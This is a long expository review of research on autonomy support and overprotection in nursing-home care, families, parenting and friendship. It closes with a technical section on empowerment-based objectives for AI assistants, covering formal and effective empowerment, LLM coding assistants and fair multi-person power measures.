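Custers, Kuin and colleagues (2011) later judged morning care by a different standard. For *Need support and wellbeing during morning care activities*, they filmed residents of four Dutch nursing homes and examined how far carers supported the residents' needs for relatedness, autonomy and competence. By this standard, a carer who does up every button at a resident's request can do much better than one who silently watches the resident struggle.

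Researchers filmed each resident three times, with a different carer each time, so that the results depended less on any one pairing. On average, carers met residents' needs moderately well. Residents whose carers gave more support had higher wellbeing during care. This does not show that the support made them happier, because it is also easier to be patient with someone who is already cheerful.

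Residents with more severe physical impairments received more support for their needs. The opposite could have been expected, since they take longer to dress and are less able to insist on anything. Perhaps carers slow down when someone plainly cannot manage, or a longer wash gives them more time to talk. The result also fits Baltes's finding that residents get attention when they need help, and residents who can almost manage by themselves may receive the least warmth.

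Better-educated carers and those in more senior jobs gave more support. Training may explain this, but senior staff may also have more freedom to decide how long a wash should take. If so, training junior carers without giving them that freedom would achieve less than the comparison suggests.

Custers and colleagues could not establish whether good care in the morning affects how residents feel about their lives in general. A pleasant half-hour may do little for someone who spends the rest of the day alone. They also warned that observers and residents may judge the same care differently. A carer who waits two minutes while a resident fastens a button may look patient on film, but the resident may feel hurried because she saw him glance at the clock.

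## Surveys of overprotective partners and parents

Most people who need help get it at home from a partner or relative, without a researcher present. Psychologists who study these families mainly use questionnaires, which have reached far more people than observational studies or trials have and record how the help seems to the person receiving it. But people are not randomly assigned to overprotective partners, so it is hard to tell from a survey whether overprotection makes them worse off.

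### Overprotected patients

Researchers who study illness define overprotection as unnecessary help, excessive protection, or restriction by someone who underestimates what the patient can do. They ask patients how well this description fits their partner, and compare the answers with how the patients are coping. The score therefore partly reflects the patient's opinion. If a man who has had a heart attack complains that his wife won't let him carry the shopping, researchers can't tell from a questionnaire whether he is fit to carry it.

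Patients with overprotective partners mostly do worse than other patients. *Dyadic Coping in Couples*, a review of research on how couples handle stress, describes Dutch patients with cancer or chronic lung disease who had less sense of control and more distress if their partners were overprotective. Dutch heart patients with overprotective partners gained less confidence in their own abilities, Italian heart patients took less part in their treatment, and Americans with diabetes kept to their diets less well. The exception is a study of heart attack patients, in which overprotection made no difference to how well they adapted and the more protective couples were closer.

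Among cancer patients, overprotection was associated with a less happy marriage only if the patient was very distressed or physically impaired. Perhaps only patients who feel reasonably well can shrug off a partner's fussing.

Patients may feel overprotected because of how their relatives treat them, rather than how much help they get. Researchers interviewed stroke patients and the relatives who looked after them, then filmed each pair doing four tasks together. Patients felt more overprotected when their relatives had an overcontrolling manner, showed more negative feeling and resented them. Getting more help than they needed was unrelated to how overprotected they felt. If this is right, "overprotection" is a misleading name for what these patients were reporting, because those who say a relative does too much for them may have noticed the relative's resentment.

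Other patients describe real restrictions. *Facilitators and barriers of life-space mobility in older adults with ischemic stroke* reports that many older people had relatives who watched them constantly, did most of their housework and personal care, and expected them to stay indoors unless somebody could go with them. Even if the family is kind, a person in this position loses the chance to walk to the shop.

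Not all patients mind the extra attention. *Experience and Perceptions among Older Outpatients after Myocardial Infarction* reports interviews in which 7 heart attack patients described more protection than they needed and 24 reported no excessive pressure. One 79-year-old man said his family's constant warnings to be careful were for his own good, "but it also hurts me." Another man, also 79, took it as a good sign that his children, who had never asked about his health before, now asked about his breathing.

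### Control or love

In *Intrusive social support among Black and White individuals with type 2 diabetes*, Naqvi, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at why people react so differently. They interviewed 16 Black and 16 White Americans about what their closest relatives and friends did for them without asking, did for them even though they could do it themselves, or stopped them from doing.

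Hardly anyone objected to help with things they could do themselves. One man said he could obviously prepare his own medication, but his wife did it because they had divided up the household jobs and this was one of hers. He might well have scored as overprotected on a questionnaire that counted unnecessary help.

Almost everyone said that nobody restricted them, though they had different ideas of what a restriction was. For example, a woman of 39 had a friend who bought her diet drinks even when she asked for ordinary ones. She saw this as concern and did not want to call it a restriction. But the friend had still replaced the woman's decision with her own, which is what Darwall objects to in paternalism. This did little harm because the woman bought her own groceries and could get whatever drink she liked, but it could do much more harm to someone who can't leave the house.

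The interviewers then asked how people would feel if somebody did restrict them. Many White participants strongly disliked the idea, and one said, "last time I checked, this was a free country." Black participants were divided. A 43-year-old man said he would be insulted, and a 50-year-old woman wanted to control her own life, "good or bad." But a 60-year-old man was glad that his family told him to stop drinking beer, saying, "If they didn't care, they wouldn't say nothing." White participants also recognized that people nagged them out of love, but they still disliked it. One woman knew that her friend meant well by urging her to eat better, but she didn't intend to eat cauliflower pizza.

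These interviews are weak evidence about race. The White participants were about eight years older on average, and 15 of the 16 had graduated from college, compared with 7 of the 16 Black participants. None of the researchers who conducted or analysed the interviews was Black. Most of the quotations in which a participant excuses control because it comes from love are from a Black man aged 60, apparently the same one each time. The interviews are much better evidence that two people can experience the same treatment differently, one as control and the other as love.

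Both groups generally preferred suggestions to orders, but some people were grateful for orders afterwards. A 71-year-old White man hadn't always liked it when his wife insisted that he see a dietician and told him what not to eat. "I still have my feet," he said. Diabetes can lead to foot amputation, so her pressure may have done him a great deal of good, though he might also have kept his feet if she had been gentler.

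### Overprotective and controlling parents

Research on parents is much more extensive. Overparenting, or helicopter parenting, usually means that parents hover over adolescent or adult children and solve problems the children could solve themselves. *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms* (Zhang and Ji, 2024) pools 52 studies of 20,357 young people, most of them around 20 years old. *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring’s Mental Health* pools 44 studies, and its search included Chinese databases. *Internalizing and externalizing correlates of parental overprotection* pools 29 studies that used the same questionnaire about how people remember their upbringing.

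Two larger meta-analyses concern autonomy support. *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting* (Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, 2024) pooled 238 studies with more than 126,000 participants from 38 countries. It compared autonomy support with psychological control, in which parents pressure children through guilt, threats or the withdrawal of love. *Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Association of Parental Autonomy Support* (Pinquart and Nguyen, 2026) pooled 404 studies from 53 countries to examine whether children whose parents supported their autonomy had fewer emotional problems, such as anxiety, and fewer behaviour problems, such as aggression.

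| Meta-analysis | What the parents did | How the children were | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ji | Overparenting | Depression | 0.15 |
| | | Anxiety | 0.14 |
| *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring’s Mental Health* | Overparenting | Depression | 0.20 |
| | | Anxiety | 0.16 |
| | | Life satisfaction | 0.09 |
| *Internalizing and externalizing correlates of parental overprotection* | Overprotection | Emotional and behaviour problems | 0.14 to 0.18 |
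| Bradshaw and colleagues | Autonomy support | Well-being | 0.30 |
| | Psychological control | Ill-being, such as depression | 0.26 |
| Pinquart and Nguyen | Autonomy support | Emotional problems | −0.18 |
| | | Behaviour problems | −0.13 |

These correlations are modest. Suppose we split young people in half by how depressed they are, and again by how overprotective their parents are. With a correlation of 0.15, about 55 of every 100 with more overprotective parents would be in the more depressed half, compared with about 45 of every 100 others. With the correlation of 0.30 between autonomy support and well-being, the split would be about 60 to 40. We therefore can't reliably judge whether a particular student is depressed from how overprotective their parents are.

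Overparenting is also less strongly linked to children's problems than psychological control is. One reason may be that overinvolved parents do some useful things, such as noticing that the rent is due, while almost no one benefits from forms of psychological control such as being made to feel guilty.

Bradshaw and colleagues' results also suggest that autonomy support is more than the absence of control. When they allowed for how controlling parents were, the correlation between autonomy support and well-being fell only slightly, to 0.26. When they allowed for autonomy support, psychological control still correlated with ill-being, at 0.20, but no longer correlated significantly with well-being. They suggest that parents who stop controlling a child may relieve the child's distress, but that a child also needs active support to do well. These results favour Tanaka and colleagues' view that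 support and control are separate dimensions over Reeve's view that they are opposites. However, only 13 of the 238 studies measured both kinds of parenting and both kinds of outcome, so the analysis depends heavily on combining studies that each measured only some of them.

### Close friends

Unlike parents and carers, friends usually have no authority or advantage over the people they help, and each friend can both give and receive support. Deci and colleagues surveyed pairs of close friends for *On the benefits of giving as well as receiving autonomy support* (2006). People who received more autonomy support from a friend felt that the friendship met more of their psychological needs, and they were more willing to rely on the friend emotionally. Nursing-home residents were likewise more willing to rely on the staff if they experienced more autonomy.

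In the second survey, people who gave more autonomy support also had a higher opinion of the friendship, regardless of how much support they received. When Deci and colleagues compared the two, giving support predicted a person's well-being better than receiving it did. Supporting a friend may make people happier, or happy people may find it easier to listen to a friend's plans without interfering.

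If giving support does help the giver, people who need a lot of care miss a benefit that they won't get from being helped, however well. The woman with the cardigan receives support every morning but may seldom have the chance to give any. Her carer could ask her advice about his daughter's wedding while she does up her buttons.

### Whether overprotection does the harm

Several other things could explain why overprotected people are worse off. The most obvious is that people who are struggling attract more help. A stroke patient in *The dyadic self‐care experience of stroke survivors and their caregivers* said he could brush his teeth and wash his face, but his weak arm made this so inconvenient that he relied on his wife. A survey would record a protective wife and a dependent patient, but would not show that his weak arm came before her help.

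However, *The Association Between Cardiac Illness-Related Distress and Partner Support* reports that among roughly 100 heart patients, the more depressed ones had less overprotective partners, but only in couples where the partner did little to help the patient cope. Perhaps some partners give up on a patient who stays miserable. If so, a survey of such couples could make overprotection look less harmful than it is.

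#### Who answers the questionnaire

Another difficulty is that the same person often reports both the help and its supposed effects. A depressed student may see his mother's phone calls as hovering, while his cheerful sister sees the same kind of calls as ordinary. Zhang and Ji found a correlation of 0.18 between overparenting and depression when the young people reported how their parents behaved, but only 0.01 when the parents did. For anxiety, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.01.

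This seriously challenges the idea that hovering itself makes students depressed. If overparenting did much harm regardless of how the child saw it, parents' reports should correlate at least slightly with students' depression, even if parents are bad at noticing that they hover. Oddly, Zhang and Ji found no significant difference when they tested whether it mattered that one person had answered both questionnaires, although that test must have compared almost the same two sets of results. The correlation of 0.01 is also uncertain because far fewer reports came from parents than from their children, and the true value could plausibly be as high as about 0.1.

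The results for autonomy support hold up better on this test. Pinquart and Nguyen found that its correlation with emotional problems was about 0.1 weaker when different people reported on the parent and the child. Since about four-fifths of their studies used a single source, this implies correlations of roughly −0.20 with one source and −0.10 with two. So about half of the connection may come from one person answering all the questions. For psychological control, Bradshaw and colleagues found no significant connection with children's ill-being when outsiders, such as teachers or trained observers, rated the parents.

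Self-determination theorists reasonably reply that a child's own view of her parents should matter most, because pressure works by making her feel pressured. An observer who hears a father ask about homework can't know that he asked in the same voice last week and then didn't speak to his daughter for two days. But relying on the child's view also makes the theory harder to test, since a child's gloom may affect how she sees her parents. Parents and children agree surprisingly little about the parents' behaviour, with correlations of only 0.23 to 0.28 in a meta-analysis of 80 studies cited by Tanaka and colleagues.

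Tanaka and colleagues surveyed Japanese mothers and adolescents separately, twice, four months apart. The mothers' reports of supporting autonomy predicted how far the adolescents later felt that their psychological needs were met, though the researchers had expected the adolescents' view of their mothers to matter more. Adolescents whose needs were met had fewer symptoms of depression. Because the mothers answered for themselves, a child's mood can't have directly influenced the answers, though a mother may well find it easier to be supportive when her child is doing well.

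#### What happens later

Few surveys follow people over time. About 8% of Zhang and Ji's studies did so at all, and about 24% of Bradshaw and colleagues' did. The connections mostly persist over time but get weaker. In Pinquart and Nguyen's meta-analysis, the correlation between autonomy support and emotional problems was about 0.03 weaker when researchers measured the problems later. Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) pooled studies of support for psychological needs in many kinds of relationship and also found that some effects shrank as the gap between measurements grew. Howard (2020) followed Canadian students through their first semester at university and found that helicopter parenting was not connected to their success or well-being at the end of the semester.

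Even when the help comes first, it may not be the cause. A student who is anxious in June was probably already anxious in January, and her mother may have been phoning every night because of it. Researchers therefore need to account for how people were at the start. Duan, Gao and He (2026) did this in *When support becomes a burden*, which asked 626 disadvantaged university students about overprotective teachers and advisers instead of parents. Students who reported more overprotection felt more thwarted and less capable six weeks later than their earlier answers predicted. More than a fifth of the students had dropped out of the survey by then, and the questionnaire was new, but the result is what one would expect if overprotection does some harm.

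#### Shared genes

Parents and children also share genes. An anxious mother may overprotect her child because she is anxious, and her child may inherit a tendency to anxiety. The child would then be both anxious and overprotected even if the overprotection had no effect. Adoptive families can help test this, because adoptive mothers don't pass on their genes to their children. If overprotection by these mothers were still correlated with anxiety in their children, shared genes could not be the reason.

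Twin studies can help test the opposite possibility, that children's inherited temperaments affect how their parents treat them. If parents protect identical twins more equally than fraternal twins, the children's temperaments probably cause some of the protectiveness.

Zhang and Ji classified their studies only as cross-sectional or longitudinal, with no category for adoption or twin studies, so genes could account for any share of the correlations they reported. Pinquart and Nguyen also pooled simple correlations, which do not control for genes. Even studies that use genetic designs to examine how anxiety runs in families have not established how much children influence their parents.

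Comparing a family with itself on different days avoids part of this problem. Bülow, Neubauer and colleagues (2022), in *Universal ingredients to parenting teens*, collected daily reports from 159 Dutch adolescents and their parents for 100 days. In most families, adolescents felt better on days when their parents were warmer and gave more autonomy support. Genes and family income don't change from day to day, so they can't explain this pattern. But a teenager's bad mood could still start an argument in which the parent becomes controlling.

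These studies provide fairly good evidence that autonomy support does children some good, but only weak evidence that overparenting by itself makes them depressed. The experiments in which children gave up sooner after an adult took over show that taking over can cause harm, but only over a few minutes. Most of the surveys measured only how students felt, so they could miss a student who is cheerful but doesn't know how to fill in a form because his mother fills in all of his.

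### Whether autonomy matters everywhere

Ryan and Deci say that everyone needs autonomy. Critics have long suspected that this is a Western preference that psychologists have mistaken for human nature. They argue that in societies that value loyalty, obedience and close family ties, a parent who insists on obedience may be teaching a child something useful, and the child may take the demand as a sign of belonging.

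Self-determination theorists reply that the critics confuse autonomy with independence, since a daughter can follow her parents' wishes willingly. Soenens, Park and colleagues (2018), in *The Moderating Role of Vertical Collectivism in South-Korean Adolescents’ Perceptions*, point out that parents can teach even loyalty in a way that supports autonomy, by explaining why it matters to them and listening to what the child thinks.

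The recent meta-analyses mostly favour the theorists. Bradshaw and colleagues found that neither a country's individualism nor its respect for hierarchy changed the main correlations. Slemp and colleagues also found broadly stable effects, and one of the exceptions counts against the critics, because autonomy support was less strongly linked to willing motivation in more individualistic countries. Ryan is an author of both papers, but Pinquart and Nguyen, who also drew on a theory that treats autonomy as independence, reached a similar conclusion. Only 8% of the variation in their correlations with emotional problems came from differences between countries, while 70% came from differences between studies within the same country.

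Pinquart and Nguyen also tested the distinction between autonomy and independence. Some of their studies measured whether parents encouraged children to act on their own values, and others measured whether parents encouraged them to decide and solve problems without help. Encouraging children to act on their own values had a stronger negative correlation with emotional problems (−0.22) than encouraging independence did (−0.13). In countries where people accept large differences in power, the correlation was about as strong as elsewhere for acting on one's own values, but weaker for independence. The critics therefore seem to be right about independence, which is what many of them had in mind.

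These comparisons have limits. Bradshaw and colleagues had fewer than five studies for each correlation they reported for Africa and for South America, and nearly half of their studies came from North America. Researchers also gave each country a single score for its culture. Pinquart and Nguyen's scores are based on a survey of employees, who may have little in common with the families in the parenting studies. *The Relationship between Parenting Behaviors and Adolescent Well-Being* reports that the effects of parenting varied with how well parents' and adolescents' cultural outlooks matched, which a national score can't measure.

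#### The same words, heard differently

Soenens, Park and colleagues compared people within one country instead of using national scores. They asked 137 South Korean adolescents, aged 16 on average, to imagine a parent telling them to study more after a poor grade. Some read about a supportive parent and others about a controlling one. Those who read about the controlling parent saw the parent as more controlling and expected to feel more frustrated. The difference was smaller, but still present, among adolescents who believed more strongly in family hierarchy. Those adolescents were also more likely to say they would simply obey, whichever version they had read.

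So culture affected how much pressure the adolescents perceived in the same words, but even those who accepted their parents' authority could tell the two versions apart. The adolescents were imagining the conversation, and may have felt differently in a real one with their own mother about their own grade.

People can also disagree about what counts as support. Soenens and colleagues describe research in which adolescents in Ghana took their parents' offers of choice as encouragement to be independent, or even to separate from the family, rather than as support for their autonomy. Children whose parents offered them more choice were doing better in the United States but not in Ghana. In the meta-analysis of overparenting that included Chinese databases, young people in non-Western samples who had more overprotective parents were slightly more satisfied with their lives (a correlation of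 0.15), perhaps because they took the attention as a sign of affection.

In an earlier defence of the theory, Soenens, Vansteenkiste and Van Petegem (2015) applied its universal claim to parenting that children *perceive* as supportive or controlling. They can therefore accept the findings from Ghana, but this also makes the theory rather too hard to disprove. Whenever a supportive practice fails somewhere, the theory's defenders can say that people there did not experience it as supportive.

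The theory can still be tested, because it predicts that people who feel pressured will be worse off wherever they live. Researchers have tested this in China, Peru, Belgium and the United States, and in all four countries people whose need for autonomy was frustrated had lower well-being. The man of 60 whose family told him to stop drinking beer isn't necessarily a counterexample, because he agreed with them and so may not have felt pressured.

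Reeve's list of supportive behaviours is therefore a good starting point for carers, but it can't replace finding out how a particular person sees those behaviours. A carer who holds up three cardigans and asks a resident which one she would like probably thinks he is respecting her wishes, but she may wonder why he still doesn't know, after two years, that she likes the blue one.

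## Empowerment as a mathematical goal for AI assistants

A carer who brings a woman her usual blue cardigan, instead of letting her choose from three, saves her some trouble but gets it wrong on the day she wants a change. Designers of AI assistants face a similar problem, because an assistant usually has to infer what a person wants from what she has said or done so far. Some researchers think an assistant could avoid much of this guesswork by increasing her influence over what happens, which should help her get whatever she turns out to want.

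### The trouble with guessing

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes how an assistant usually guesses a person's goal. It keeps a list of goals she might have, and treats a goal as more likely when her actions seem to lead towards it. This works well if the list is short and includes the right goal, but it can fail badly if the right goal is missing or she acts less sensibly than the assistant expects. In some of the paper's simulations, the assistant moved a heavy block onto the square that a simulated person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it never corrected its mistake.

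Du and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that guesses her goal might open only door B. A robot that tries to increase her influence would open both B and C. It would have no reason to open door A, which is too small for her, or door D, which leads to the same place as C.

Du and colleagues also imagine someone whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the other end or clear a path. They say either might be appropriate, but a robot that clears a path leaves her to do the walking and doesn't need to know where she is going.

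### Measuring influence in bits

To build such an assistant, researchers need a way to measure influence. The usual measure comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*. They wanted a single quantity that could guide any animal or robot, whatever its body or surroundings, and were not designing it for assistants. They noticed that nearby sugar gives a bacterium more options, as high rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person, and that players of the board game Othello do better when they keep more moves available.

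Counting available moves is not enough, though, because two moves can have the same result and one move can have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used communication theory, treating an agent's actions as a message sent into the world and what happens later as the message received.

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

formal empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all choices of p(a)

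A is the person's action, or a sequence of *n* actions, and *a* is one particular possibility. S is the state of things *n* steps later, and *s* is one particular state. The probability that she takes action *a* is p(a), the probability that *s* follows if she does is p(s|a), and the overall probability of *s* is p(s). Σ means we add up the results for every combination of action and state. Log₂ *x* is the power to which we raise 2 to get *x*, so log₂ 4 is 2.

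The mutual information between a person's actions and later states, I(A; S), measures how much an observer who saw only the later state would learn, on average, about what she had done. Her formal empowerment is the highest value of I(A; S) across all possible probability distributions over her available actions.

Suppose a resident has four buttons by her bed, which reliably turn on the light, start the radio, open the blind and call a carer. If she presses each of them equally often, each outcome has an overall probability of 1/4, but is certain once she presses its button. Each combination of button and outcome that occurs contributes log₂ (1 ÷ 1/4) = 2, so the average is 2 bits. No other way of pressing the buttons gives a higher average, so her formal empowerment is 2 bits. If somebody disconnects all four buttons, the same thing happens whatever she presses. Then p(s|a) and p(s) are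 both 1, and her formal empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

Unreliable buttons reduce the figure quickly. Suppose there are two buttons, one to make the room warmer and one to make it cooler, and each has the wrong effect 25% of the time. She gets the most information through by pressing them equally often:

0.75 × log₂ (0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × log₂ (0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits

The same calculation gives 1 bit with perfect buttons and about 0.53 bits with a 10% chance of the wrong effect. So even this error rate takes away nearly half of her influence.

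Formal empowerment is a maximum, so it describes what a person could do, not what she does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing an agent's controller and studying the empty shell that remains. A resident who never touches her buttons has the same empowerment, 2 bits, as one who presses them all day.

The result also depends on how far ahead we look. A locked front door makes no difference to what a resident in an upstairs bedroom can bring about in the next minute, but it may make a large difference over the next hour. The basic version also assumes that she chooses all *n* actions in advance, without adjusting them as she sees what happens.

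The original definition counts only effects that an agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a neurosurgeon might see you making a particular neuron fire, but if you never notice the result, you won't know you have that control. Researchers working on assistants have mostly measured effects on the state of the world instead.

Being able to produce an effect can add to an agent's empowerment even if the effect is useless. One of Klyubin and colleagues' examples is an agent that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes can see.

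### From guiding a robot to guiding its help

Du and colleagues proposed that an assistant should try to increase the person's empowerment rather than its own. They train assistants by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries things out and gradually learns to do whatever earns a higher score, known as the reward. They simply add the person's formal empowerment to this score:

reward = ordinary reward + *c* × the person's formal empowerment

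The ordinary reward covers general requirements, such as not bumping into things. The number *c* sets how much empowerment counts compared with them.

A program can calculate formal empowerment exactly in a small grid world, but not quickly enough to help a person who is steering a vehicle. Du and colleagues therefore used a substitute that takes less computation. The program simulates many random sequences of actions from the present situation, records where each one ends, and calculates the variance of the end points, a measure of their spread. If the end points are far apart, the person presumably has many options.

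This substitute can be misleading. Suppose someone can reach only two rooms, 10 metres apart. The variance is 25, and she has 1 bit of formal empowerment. If she could reach ten rooms, spaced a metre apart, she would have about 3.3 bits, but the variance would be only about 8. The end points may also vary for reasons unrelated to her actions. A lift that stops at random floors would produce a lot of variance but give its passenger no control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut assumes that random disturbances are small compared with the effects of actions, and similar everywhere.

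### Influence that people actually use

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, changed what the assistant tries to increase. Their effective empowerment measures the influence that a person has through the actions she actually takes, so it leaves out the search for a maximum:

effective empowerment = the average of Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | sₜ)

Aₜ is the person's action at time *t*, sₜ is the situation she is in, and S⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later moment. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead that moment tends to be. If γ is 0.9, the average is about ten steps. The sum over time also gives the assistant a reason to act now in ways that will give the person more influence later, although later influence counts for less.

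To see the difference between the two measures, suppose a resident can choose among four cardigans and always gets the one she picks. Her formal empowerment over what she wears is 2 bits. If she wears all four equally often, her effective empowerment is also 2 bits. If she picks the blue one 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, her effective empowerment falls to about 0.85 bits. If she always picks the blue one, it is zero, even though she can still choose any of the four.

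Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, explain effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, only one of whom has a key. They say that the agent with the key has more effective empowerment, even if that agent chooses not to leave. That is true of formal empowerment, but they define effective empowerment by actual behaviour, so a key that an agent never uses does not increase it.

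Myers and colleagues made this choice partly because an assistant can observe what people do, but not everything they might have done. They also wanted the assistant to help people reach the states they care about rather than all possible states, and what people do is some guide to what they care about.

To estimate effective empowerment, they train neural networks to distinguish futures that followed a given situation from futures taken from elsewhere. One part of the system receives the person's latest action as input and another does not, and the assistant's reward is based on the difference between their outputs. If a person is 20% likely to end up in the kitchen, but 80% likely once we know that she has turned left, turning left contributes log₂ (0.8 / 0.2) = 2 bits when she does end up there. An assistant can increase its reward by clearing the way to the kitchen, so that turning left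 makes more difference to where she goes.

### What the reward theorem guarantees

Myers and colleagues also proved a theorem that connects effective empowerment to how well people achieve their goals:

√E ≤ (β / e) × J, which is the same as J ≥ (e / β) × √E

E is effective empowerment. J is the person's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the goals she might have. The constant *e* is about 2.72. β measures how consistently she chooses actions that serve her goal, and someone with a β of zero would choose at random.

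The theorem therefore sets a minimum for the average reward. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that β equals *e*. If the assistant raises effective empowerment from 0.04 to 0.16, the minimum rises from 0.2 to 0.4. But someone who was already getting an average reward of 0.5 may gain nothing, or even lose a little, because a higher minimum does not imply a higher reward. For a given level of effective empowerment, the minimum is also lower for people who choose more consistently, since doubling β halves it.

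The proof makes four assumptions. The person's goal is equally likely to be any state of the world, and every state can be reached. She is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that she makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. The assistant looks far enough ahead, with γ close to 1.

Real people aren't equally likely to have every possible goal, as the argument assumes. Hardly anyone wants a broken hip, for example. Myers and colleagues say that the argument can be adapted to other distributions of goals by adding a correction, but the designer would then need to know something about what people want, which the method was supposed to avoid. The average also covers all possible goals, so it could be high even if a particular woman did badly at the goal she actually had.

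In a step that appears only in the proof, Myers and colleagues reason that, over a long enough horizon, where a person ends up no longer depends on where she started or on any one thing she did. This excludes permanent losses, such as an amputated foot. It also means that an action's direct effects have worn off by the time that matters for the theorem. The action still carries information about the distant future, but only because it reveals her goal, which she will still be pursuing. If she turns left towards the kitchen today, we learn that she likes cooking, and can predict that she will often be in the kitchen next year. The theorem is therefore less about influence in the ordinary sense than Myers and colleagues' description suggests.

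Myers and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. For example, having a child leaves a couple with far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but a couple who want a child would not want an assistant to try to keep them childless for that reason. Myers and colleagues also warn that somebody could reverse the sign in the formula to build an assistant that reduces a political opponent's influence.

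### Writing only the predictable part

These methods were designed for agents that move around simulated worlds. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models, which produce text one word or part of a word at a time. The paper focuses on coding assistants, which often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then goes wrong because the assistant has made a decision that belonged to the programmer.

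A method called Empower trains an assistant to write the predictable part of a text and then stop. A program picks a random point in an existing text, and a language model estimates how likely the continuation was. The program keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and the assistant learns to write only that much.

Suppose a woman writing to her sister has typed "I am looking forward to". The model gives "seeing" a probability of 95%, "you" 95%, "on" 90% and "Sunday" 30%. The first three words together have a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81%. Adding "Sunday" reduces this to about 24%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant would learn to write "seeing you on" and let her type the day.

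Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of about 80% in their main simulations, but only about 6% in their study with real programmers. The lower threshold is less risky than it sounds because the probabilities of successive words are multiplied together. Twenty words in a row with a probability of 87% each have a total probability of about 6%. But the lower threshold still lets the assistant write a good deal of text that the model can't predict with confidence.

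Predictability is only loosely connected to effective empowerment. If we can predict what someone will write next, seeing her write it can't tell us much about the rest of the text, so predictability sets an upper limit on her effective empowerment at that point. The limit is approximate because Ellis and colleagues estimate it from a single example and from a model's predictions instead of the person's own habits. They also consider only one choice at a time.

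We also can't conclude from an upper limit that unpredictable words matter. A programmer's name for a variable may be hard to guess yet make no difference to what the program does. Predictable words can matter a great deal. A helpful machine should not say a bride's "I do" for her, even though it is very easy to predict.

### A fair objective for many people

All these methods serve one person at a time. Yang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves the rest of the team with nowhere to meet. This can happen without any intent to harm, because the assistant's objective doesn't include the rest of the team. A nursing home has the same problem whenever residents share a carer.

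In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an objective for an assistant that affects many people. They call the assistant a robot. They start with requirements they think any such objective should meet, and prove which formulas satisfy them.

The robot first considers each goal that a person might have and asks how likely she would be to achieve it if she tried, counting later success for less. Heitzig and Potham call this her capability for that goal. The robot never tries to find out which goal she really has. It then combines her capabilities into a figure for her individual power, in bits:

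individual power = log₂ of the sum of (capability)^ζ over all possible goals

The requirements at this stage include that all goals count equally, that adding a goal the person cannot reach makes no difference, and that reliable options are worth more than unreliable ones. The last requirement means ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, someone who can be sure of achieving any of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power, while someone with a 50% chance of achieving each has log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

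The next step combines the power of different people:

total power = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξ × individual power) over all people

This formula also counts everyone equally, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one always raises the total. The number ξ sets how strongly the formula favours weaker people. With ξ at 1, two people with 3 bits each have a total power of 2, while two people with 1 bit and 5 bits have a total of only about 0.9.

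If ξ is 3 and eight people each have only 1 bit of power, meaning a choice between two things, no increase in the power of seven of them can make up for taking away the eighth person's choice. Heitzig and Potham admit that this may seem extreme, and defend it by comparing it to minimal individual rights.

Finally, the robot combines total power across time and across possible outcomes. The requirements allow several formulas, including some that are indifferent to inequality or risk. Heitzig and Potham chose ones that give the robot a reason to avoid uncertain prospects and periods of very low power. The robot then picks actions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, because the formula almost certainly misses some aspects of power and maximizing the score could be dangerous.

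#### How it differs from formal empowerment

The table compares formal empowerment with individual power for a person who makes a single choice and always picks the action most likely to achieve her goal. Every outcome is a possible goal, and ζ is 2.

| Situation | Formal empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Four actions, each with its own certain outcome | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| One certain outcome, whatever she does | 0 | 0 |
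| Two outcomes, 10% chance of the wrong one | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Two outcomes, 25% chance of the wrong one | 0.19 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Two outcomes, decided by a coin toss | 0 | −1 bit |

Heitzig and Potham's measure gives similar values to formal empowerment except when outcomes depend mainly on chance. They regard a coin toss as worse than a fixed outcome, because a person can't rely on either result of the toss. Formal empowerment is zero in both cases.

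A bigger difference is that individual power depends on how people actually behave. If a resident often presses the wrong button, her individual power falls, but her formal empowerment stays the same because it is calculated for the best possible use of the buttons. Individual power can also depend on her beliefs about the robot and other people.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that a robot that maximises formal empowerment can prefer to give people influence over things irrelevant to any goal they might have. For example, a control panel that can turn a corridor lamp any of 1,024 colours provides 10 bits of empowerment. A panel with four buttons, each of which brings one of the four things a resident might want, provides only 2 bits, so the robot would install the lamp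 panel.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that a robot shouldn't maximise how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens, either. Suppose somebody rewires the four buttons so that each always brings the wrong thing, and the resident keeps pressing the one marked with what she wants. An observer who knows the wiring can still tell exactly what she wanted, though she never gets it. They conclude that guarantees have to start from whether people achieve their goals, but they don't claim that any of these measures, including individual power, is a safe objective by itself.

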